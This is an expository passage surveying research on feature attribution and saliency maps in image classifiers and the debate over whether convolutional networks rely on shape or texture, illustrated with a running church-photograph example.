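*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can learn from attributions about how a network responds when a feature changes. Its main result covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness, as before, means that the attributions sum to the output for the photograph minus the output for the baseline (or the average output, if there are several baselines). Linearity means that when the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature receives the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole network. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.

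Two small functions show the problem. Let x be the height of a steeple, with x = 0 in the baseline and x = 1 in the photograph, and let two networks compute these church scores:

```
rising:   f(x) = x
falling:  g(x) = 3x       up to x = 0.5
          g(x) = 2 - x    beyond x = 0.5
```

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the photograph. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the gradient of f is always 1, while that of g is 3 for the first half and −1 for the second, so both average 1. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the steeple an attribution of 1 in both networks. Any other complete method would do the same, because the attributions must add up to the difference in score and the steeple is the only feature. But if the steeple were 20% taller, f would rise to 1.2 and g would fall to 0.8. The user cannot tell from the attribution which of the two networks they have.

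Adding more features doesn't make the two heat maps differ. If both networks ignore the sky and the trees, completeness and linearity give those features an attribution of 0 in both maps. An attribution of 0 can be just as misleading. If the score rises and then falls back to its starting value between the baseline and the photograph, the steeple gets an attribution of 0, even though the score may be changing steeply at the photograph itself.

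The general theorem needs two conditions. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The class of possible networks must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the photograph and consist of two straight pieces elsewhere. Networks with rectification satisfy this at moderate sizes, since they compute functions made of straight pieces. Under these conditions, every rule for guessing "rising" or "falling" from the attributions obeys

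```
  lowest chance of a right answer among all rising networks
+ lowest chance of a right answer among all falling networks  ≤  1
```

The proof uses two networks with the same attributions, one rising and one falling. The rule has the same input in both cases, so it answers "rising" with the same probability p. It is right with probability p for the rising network and 1 − p for the falling one, which averages to one half, the same as a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to whether a feature matters at all, and to groups of features, such as all the pixels of a steeple.

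This result concerns worst cases. A rule might still do well on the networks that training tends to produce, but showing this would require further assumptions about the data or the training. There is some evidence that the failures aren't confined to rare cases. The paper proves that for simple curves of the form ax^n − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time for suitable baselines.

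Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained convolutional networks on three collections of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothing, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks per collection and computed attributions for 20 test pictures, sampling 10 pixels for each test. They tried to predict from a pixel's attribution whether brightening it would raise the output more than darkening it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Predictions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and LIME were all close to random guessing. On tables of numbers, such as chemical measurements of wines, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. The picture results may understate how well these methods work for churches, because a steeple covers hundreds or thousands of pixels and a single pixel rarely matters much to a classifier.

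### What the theorems leave possible

If the score is a plain weighted sum of the features, most attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. In the example above, the gradient would be 1 for the rising network and −1 for the falling one. But how small the changes must be depends on the network, and replacing a steeple is not a small change.

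The theorems also don't apply to a user who changes the picture and runs the network again. The paper gives a formula for how many runs this takes if the changes are random and the output cannot change faster than the input. Suppose the user wants to know whether altering a pixel by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If it can, n random trials will detect this with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6^n, or 92% for five trials, and there are no false alarms. For ten pixels together, exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. No one could search all possible changes to a steeple this way, but testing one particular change, such as painting the steeple out, takes only one extra run.

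### Maps of networks with random weights

A heat map should at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from last to first. In the label test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the heat map for a church image looks the same after either change, it can't be explaining what the network learned about churches.

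They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and both tests on smaller networks for digits and clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Selvaraju and colleagues had multiplied Grad-CAM by this finer map to bring out the tiger cat's stripes, and that combination failed too. Crisp stripes in the combined map are therefore weak evidence that the network used them.

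The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the maps remained similar when they ignored the signs of the values. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

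The two-map network from the first section shows how both can happen. Suppose we replace its church weights of 2 and 0.5 with random values, −1 and 1. In the class activation map, the corner with the tower changes from 8.5 to −3, so the tower now counts against "church". The other three cells become 1, 2 and 2. A heat map of the absolute values would still show the tower as the brightest cell.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network, and some looked strikingly similar. They attribute this to convolution itself. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter outputs are positive, because rectification sets the negative ones to zero. That pattern changes at edges but is constant across a uniform surface. A dark steeple against a pale sky has sharp edges, so it might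 stand out on such a map even if the network had learned nothing about steeples.

### Objections to the checks

Later studies accept that maps should depend on the weights, but they dispute what failing these tests means. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the weight test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and even Guided Backpropagation passed. In one example, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso that determined the label, while a random network's map also marked the rest of the picture. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) infers that a failed check does not show a method to be insensitive to the weights in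 general. A photograph with a single bird in the middle is probably a poor test case, because the outline of the bird and the evidence for "bird" are in the same place.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to a flaw in the scoring. Maps score better the more they change after randomisation, so pure noise scores well because any two noise maps look very different. They prove that uninformative random maps score close to the best possible on the usual similarity measure. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

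Binder and colleagues also argue that if the lower layers do not respond to a smooth sky, the layers above them cannot either, so an accurate map should leave the sky dark both before and after the top layers are randomised. When they kept the layers of VGG-16 up to the twelfth and randomised the rest, surfaces such as a lake and grass stayed irrelevant. Networks with skip connections, which copy values past a layer, change even less. When the team randomised single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated.

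This explains why a good map may change only a little when part of a network is random, but it cannot explain why, as the 2018 study reported, Guided Backpropagation's maps look the same when no trained weights are left. The checks are therefore useful for finding methods whose maps do not depend on the network on a given task, but they are a poor way to rank the others. They are still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new vision transformer, and its maps changed a great deal.

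### Cues that nobody suspects

Suppose many of the church photographs in a training set came from one tourist board and carried its logo. A network might learn to recognise churches by the logo, and its makers might hope heat maps would reveal this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heat maps would alert a user who did not already suspect such a problem.

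They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade X-rays of knees and to name dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a spurious cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every picture of one class. To test whether a network used the cue, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the network reassigned them to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They then made heat maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of a picture), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

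When the tag was in the picture, the maps of spurious networks highlighted it. The team scored how similar each map was to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog breeds, spurious networks scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, but normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81. A highlighted tag was therefore hardly any evidence that the network used it. The difference was clearer for hand X-rays, where spurious networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 and normal ones 0.46 to 0.61. With the blurred background, all the methods did poorly, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

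A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one. On such pictures, the maps of spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 with three of the methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the cue. The numbers alone are weak support for this, since by the paper's own rule of thumb scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity. But a difference between two maps is of little use to someone who has only one of the networks, and it can't point to a tag that isn't in the picture.

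The test with people is easier to interpret. The team asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about the possible cues. The study tested SmoothGrad maps, lists of the most influential training pictures, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has defined. The table gives the median ratings.

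| Explanation shown | Unaware, normal network | Unaware, spurious network | Aware, normal network | Aware, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Heat maps seem to have made unaware participants slightly more doubtful about the spurious network, but as a group they did not reject it, since their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale. Only participants who knew about the cues and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious network. Participants who knew about the cues and saw heat maps gave the same median ratings as the unaware participants, 4 for the normal network and 3 for the spurious one.

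Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 200 networks on simple computer-drawn shapes such as hearts and ovals, planting a cue in the training images for 100 of them. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's heat maps whether it had been trained with the cue, and tested it on maps from 60 networks it had not encountered. The classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on heat maps of pictures without the cue, provided the pictures belonged to the class paired with the cue in training.

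They also found a weakness in the 2022 similarity scores, because in an artificial test maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect maps scored 1. So the claim that heat maps contain no trace of an unsuspected cue is too strong. Finding such a cue is still difficult in practice, because Cardozo and colleagues had to build dozens of networks with the cue before they could train their detector, and someone who has never thought of the tourist board's logo could not do that.

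### A red square that appears only in training

A heat map can also fail because the decisive feature is missing from the photograph. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 network to distinguish sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often labelled sheep as cows in the test pictures, which had no squares. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. A viewer would probably conclude that the animal's appearance had caused the mistake, when the cause was the missing square. Grad-CAM was working as designed, since it can only distribute importance over what the picture contains.

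The paper's remedy, training feature attribution, makes heat maps of the training pictures instead. For each picture, one computes how the weights would have to move to reduce the network's loss on it. If a training picture and a test picture call for similar movements, training on one helps with the other. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, from 1 when they agree to −1 when they are opposed:

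```
influence = cos( gradient of loss on test picture, gradient of loss on training picture )
```

Both gradients are with respect to the weights. The gradient of this score with respect to the training picture's pixels gives the heat map. For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the maps marked the square.

Bacha and George present the sheep as an illustration, without error rates. They also tested the maps on CIFAR-10, with 50 test pictures and the 20 most helpful training pictures for each. They kept only the 10% of a training picture's pixels that scored highest on the map, filled in the rest with an average colour and took one more training step. This lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was statistically clear when they kept up to 60% of the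 pixels, but not at 70%. In another experiment, as they put the square on a larger share of dog pictures, a larger share of the maps' brightest pixels lay inside it.

For a church, the equivalent would be a network that learned "church" from pictures with trees and labelled a treeless church "castle". An ordinary heat map might highlight the stonework, and only the maps of the training pictures could show the trees. But the method requires access to the training set, and a person still has to recognise that the trees are the problem.

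### Heat maps as an alarm for X-ray errors

In hospitals, one argument for heat maps is that a doctor can distrust a finding if the map highlights the wrong place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both networks there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for every pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as pneumonia. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors for the maps to flag.

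The maps often highlighted the wrong place. For 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the area outlined by radiologists 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it lay inside the area 88.8% of the time.

To use a heat map as a warning that a finding may be wrong, Chapagai and colleagues measured the map's concentration, which is the share of its total that fell on the chest divided by the share of the picture that the chest occupied. They compared this with the network's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a finding. The numbers below, for the convolutional network, are the chance that a randomly chosen correct finding ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

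| Test site | Confidence alone | Map concentration alone | Change from adding concentration to a confidence-based alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For both networks and at every site, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the maps to an alarm calibrated at the training hospital. At that hospital, findings with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong once confidence was taken into account, whereas in Hanoi they were more often right. Because of this reversal, adding the maps made the convolutional network's alarm worse in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal occurred because the X-rays from each hospital produced a different mix of findings. Even after they recalibrated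 the alarm with labels from Hanoi, the maps did not help it to catch wrong findings.

This is probably because a confident false finding, like a true one, comes from strong apparent evidence in the chest. If a classifier mislabelled a castle as a church, the heat map would probably highlight the building, just as it does for a real church. In networks that average their last feature maps, such as DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM shows the positive part of the evidence that makes up the class score, so it is not an independent check on that score.

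The study tested only one way of summarising a map, by how concentrated it is, and no doctors took part. A radiologist might notice something in a map that this measure does not capture.

### Where heat maps do well

The best case for heat maps comes from narrower tasks, such as predicting how the output will change if part of a picture is covered. Binder and colleagues replaced regions with blurred copies and compared the effect on the output with the maps' values. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the random-weights test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, also did better than the gradient methods. For someone who wants to know which parts of a church photograph affect the score, this test is more relevant than the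 random-weights test, although a blurred patch is itself an unusual input for a network.

Heat maps can also locate large objects that the network recognises well. In the X-ray study, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the marked area for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, compared with 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. Both networks' maps also passed the weight test. After Chapagai and colleagues recalibrated the alarm with local labels, the maps helped somewhat with findings that the networks had missed, raising the ranking score by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. A steeple is a large, distinct object, so its position on a map may well be more trustworthy than that of a faint texture.

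Heat maps can also support a suspicion a user already has. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise choosing pictures that contain the suspected cue and making the map for the class it is thought to favour. For the tourist board's logo, that means using church photographs with the logo and making a map for "church". If the logo stays dark, the suspicion weakens somewhat. If it lights up, there is still reason to check further, because in the dog-breed tests the maps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. The user can then remove the logo from the photograph and see whether the church score falls.

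## Experiments that alter the photograph: shape, texture, colour and single objects

Removing the tourist board's logo from a photograph and rerunning the network directly tests whether the network uses the logo, whereas a heat map only supports a guess. Researchers have run similar tests for shape, texture and colour, but they disagree about which property convolutional networks depend on most. Much of the disagreement arises because it is hard to change one property of a photograph without changing others.

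Covering an object can create a stronger edge than the object had, as the edge filter from the first section shows. At the left flank of the steeple, where sky with a brightness of 0.9 met stone with a brightness of 0.2, the filter's output was 2.1. Painting a black rectangle over the steeple replaces the stone with a brightness of 0, which raises the output at that flank to 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. If the church score then falls, either the missing steeple or the new rectangle could be the reason.

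Domain shift is a change in the kind of picture between training and testing. A network trained only on photographs may fail on a line drawing of a church because drawings are unfamiliar to it, even if it uses outlines to label photographs. People have seen plenty of drawings, so domain shift also distorts comparisons between networks and people. The experiments below alter the look of a whole picture or isolate one object. Later sections cover removing steeples from church photographs and changing backgrounds.

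### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In the mid-2010s, many researchers thought that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this view against the rival idea that texture matters more. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, and texture as a region with the same statistics throughout. By that definition, a wall of stone blocks is a texture, and so is a picture crowded with bottles, although each bottle has a shape.

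Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. Networks and people recognised nearly all of both, and recognised greyscale copies of the objects just as well. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings. This could be because the networks rely on texture, but they pointed out that it could also be due to domain shift, since silhouettes and drawings look unlike the photographs the networks were trained on. They therefore wanted more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture matched different labels.

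The result was the cue-conflict image, which they made by style transfer. A program adjusts a picture until it meets two conditions, both measured inside a trained convolutional network. First, its feature maps must resemble those of one photograph, say a cat, which preserves the layout. Second, for every pair of units, the program multiplies their feature maps cell by cell and adds up the products, and these totals must match those of another picture, say elephant skin. In the two-map network of the first section, the total for "tower" and "stone wall" is 4 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4. Rearranging the cells of both maps in the same way would leave it at 4, so the totals depend on which features occur together but not on where they are. A standard ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

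The team made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories, including cats, bottles, clocks and trucks but no buildings. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had labelled correctly, so that an odd answer could not come from an ingredient the networks failed to recognise. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the team grouped ImageNet's labels into the same 16 categories. The measure was

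```
shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)
```

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues note that both people and networks gave many such answers.

To find out whether the preference for texture came from the networks' design or their training data, Geirhos and colleagues made a second version of ImageNet. They gave every picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the same design can learn to rely on either shape or texture. This network ranked the correct label among its top five for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50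 trained on such photographs. When the network trained on ordinary photographs was tested on the painted pictures, the correct label was in its top five only 16.4% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias towards texture comes from ImageNet. If texture is enough to predict most of the labels, training does little to make a network use other features.

### BagNets: labels from patches 17 pixels wide

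There was already some evidence that small details are enough to classify ImageNet images. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network called BagNet by replacing many of the 3 by 3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines the values at a single position, so it does not enlarge the receptive field. As a result, each unit in BagNet's last convolutional layer depends on a patch of the image only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

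For each patch p, the network computes 2,048 feature values f(p), and a single layer of weights turns them into a score for every class. The class score for the photograph is the average over all patches:

```
S_c = average over patches p of  w_c · f(p)
```

A class activation map is computed the same way, except that here a bright cell at the steeple can depend only on the few pixels in its own patch, not on distant trees.

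With 17-pixel patches, the network ranked the correct label among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet does. With 33-pixel patches, it did so for 87.6%. A 17-pixel square covers 0.6% of a photograph 224 pixels wide and equally tall. It might contain a cross or the tip of a gable, but is unlikely to contain a steeple with the nave below it. The network also ignores how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would therefore give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle does. Similarly, a picture of five separate spires might give it more evidence for a church than a photograph of a church does.

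BagNets show that a network can get most ImageNet labels right without any information about overall shape. That does not mean that ordinary networks work the same way, so Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of patch-by-patch reasoning in ordinary networks. In one test, they masked many well-separated patches, first one at a time and then all together. If each patch contributes independently, the two sides of this equation are equal:

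```
S(photo) - S(all patches masked)  =  sum over i of [ S(photo) - S(patch i masked) ]
```

One way to test whether a network combines separate parts of a picture is to compare the effect of masking several parts together with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. In a BagNet the two are equal by design, provided the patches are far enough apart. They could differ in a network that responds to the combination of a spire above a nave. In VGG-16, parts of the picture more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

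In another test, Brendel and Bethge scrambled the photographs with a program that keeps local features but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. The program matches the same kind of totals as style transfer and is known not to work for networks such as ResNet, so this result may not apply beyond VGG. Small masks over the most informative patches also affected VGG-16 more than deeper networks. A BagNet therefore seems to be a reasonable model of VGG-16 but a poorer one of ResNet-50.

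Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on their painted version of ImageNet. The BagNet with 17-pixel patches reached 29.3% top-5 accuracy on painted pictures, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 can therefore learn to use larger structures when the training pictures require it.

### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

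- The texture in a cue-conflict image brings colour and fragments of contour with it. An answer that matches the texture's category may really be due to one of these.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. Networks that average over positions will tend to favour it for that reason alone.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

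Burgert and colleagues also object to measuring which cue a network prefers when cues conflict, because a network may follow the more conspicuous cue and still classify photographs well without it. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals.

The experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories. A bilateral filter weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while mostly preserving strong edges. On a church, it would blur the stonework but keep the outline of the steeple. Cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, disrupted global shape. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, meaning the contours of parts. Converting the photographs to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people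 did the same task, this time choosing from written category names, with a "not clear" button for pictures they could not recognise.

| Relative accuracy | Texture weakened | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
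| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy by far the most, both for every network and for people. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the difference between 28% and 62% must come from training. The modern version trained for longer, on pictures that the training program altered in more ways. But modern training is not always enough, since EfficientNet scored only 24%.

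These numbers are strong evidence that a standard ResNet-50 relies on more than separate patches of texture. If it used only texture, shuffling pieces 37 pixels wide should have reduced its accuracy much less, because each piece keeps its texture. The comparison between 80% and 28% is weaker evidence that local shape matters more than texture, because the alterations differed in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, made with nearly the same settings, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while 6 by 6 shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed four fifths of the texture might reduce accuracy much more, but it would also damage the outlines. Gaussian blur, which removes more texture than the bilateral filter, gave similar patterns across datasets.

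Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the team copied these edges onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the edges alone and 0.07 with the pieces shuffled, so the edges could account for nearly half of the loss. The added edges also interrupt contours slightly, so they are not a pure control. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 and 0.35, so part of its advantage over the basic ResNet-50 may be greater tolerance of these edges.

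Burgert and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that no alteration can isolate a feature completely, since filtering leaves some texture and shuffling leaves some shape. They also warn that some training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the test, for instance by cutting out parts, so networks trained with them may have had practice at the test. Their human results come from brief glimpses and only 16 categories.

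When the team ran the same kind of test on other sorts of pictures, ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture. This agrees with the 2018 conclusion that the training data largely determine which cues a network uses.

### Separate pictures for outlines and surfaces

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both designs. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. On average, people identified the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed with one another less about texture than about shape. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore be partly due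 to textures that people could not identify.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the formula for shape bias. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same 80% as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The benchmark also counts only 16 categories, which don't include rabbits, so if a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", its answer is recorded as "cat". With all of ImageNet's labels allowed, convolutional networks on average named the shape of a cue-conflict image 4% of the time and the texture 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. For ResNet-50, however, allowing all the labels barely changes the shape bias, which falls from 22% to just under 20%.

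They object that the suppression experiment does not fully account for fine texture and still relies on a ratio. The second objection is only partly fair, because relative accuracy compares a network's accuracy on altered photographs with its own accuracy on unaltered ones and does not divide shape by texture. They also report that the suppression benchmark did not consistently detect the increased reliance on shape that some training methods are designed to produce.

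Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, puts shape and texture in separate pictures. For a shape picture, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them, so that no outline survives. There are 20 categories with 300 pictures each. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten a distinctive surface, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. The score depends on how high the network ranks the correct label among all its labels:

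```
shape sensitivity   = average over shape pictures of    1 / (rank of the correct label)
texture sensitivity = average over texture pictures of  1 / (rank of the correct label)
shape preference    = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)
```

If the correct label ranks first for one picture, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Reporting both sensitivities distinguishes a network that is good with both cues from one that is poor with both.

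Sixty-six people tried these pictures and recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. The networks' results include these:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 58.7% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 73.4% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
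| ResNet-50, photographs and painted pictures | 74.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, one modern training recipe | 80.1% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The BagNet is a useful check on the method because it cannot take in an outline, and its measured shape sensitivity is close to zero. AlexNet has about the same accuracy but is more than three times as sensitive to shape, so networks with similar accuracy can differ in the features they are able to use. The standard ResNet-50 has almost no preference either way.

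Among many ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Among convolutional designs, those with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. Benchmarks can give very different results for adversarial training, in which a network is trained on pictures with small disturbances chosen to make it fail. The strongest version raised ResNet-50's shape bias on cue-conflict images from 22% to 74%, but on the new pictures it lowered the network's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.43 and its texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.50.

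REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape pictures, white contours on black, resemble the edge drawings that Geirhos and colleagues set aside because of domain shift. Kim and colleagues reply that convolutional networks label 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures correctly, far more than with cue-conflict images. But they chose categories with distinctive shapes or surfaces, which must have helped. They also judged the benchmark partly by whether it confirmed their expectations about each training method, some of which could be wrong. They acknowledge that the outlines may miss depth and viewpoint, and that the texture pictures may retain traces of shape.

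The shapes and textures also come from different objects, so a ResNet-50 that recognises clocks from their outlines as well as it recognises strawberries from their surfaces may not give equal weight to the outline and the stonework of a church.

### What is still in dispute

The three tests measure different things, so they can give conflicting results for the same network without any of them being wrong. Suppose a simple classifier adds 2 to a label's score if the picture has that label's shape and 3 if it has its texture.

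| Picture | Church score | Castle score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary church | 5 | 0 | church |
| Church shape, castle texture | 2 | 3 | castle |
| Church shape only | 2 | 0 | church |
| Church texture only | 3 | 0 | church |

The cue-conflict test would give this classifier a shape bias of 0%. In the suppression test, its relative accuracy would be 100% both times, so it would appear able to do without either cue. REFINED-BIAS, which tests the cues in separate pictures, would give it perfect sensitivity to both. The classifier uses both features, since losing either one lowers the church score. All three experiments can miss smaller changes in the class scores because they don't record the scores themselves. The cue-conflict test records which label the network chose, the suppression test records whether the correct category's probability was above 50%, and REFINED-BIAS records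 how high the correct label ranked.

Part of the dispute is about what "shape" and "texture" mean. In a row of identical arched windows along a nave, Burgert and colleagues would call the contour of each arch local shape. Geirhos and colleagues could count a region filled with repeated arches as texture, as they do a picture crowded with bottles. Kim and colleagues might also call the arches texture, because they define texture as a pattern that keeps repeating in patches of different sizes, and shape as geometry that does not repeat. If a network responded to single arches in small patches, the 2018 and 2025 papers could describe the same behaviour as reliance on texture and reliance on local shape respectively, and no experiment could settle which description is right.

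The titles also exaggerate the disagreement. Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, but Geirhos and colleagues had already rejected it when they trained a ResNet-50 to a shape bias of 81%. All three groups find that training can change how much a network depends on shape.

It is still unknown how much accuracy a standard ResNet-50 would lose if texture and local shape were weakened by the same amount in the same photographs. The suppression experiment did not match the strength of the two alterations, and REFINED-BIAS uses different objects for each cue. It is also unclear how strongly people would favour shape when the two cues conflict if they could recognise both equally well.

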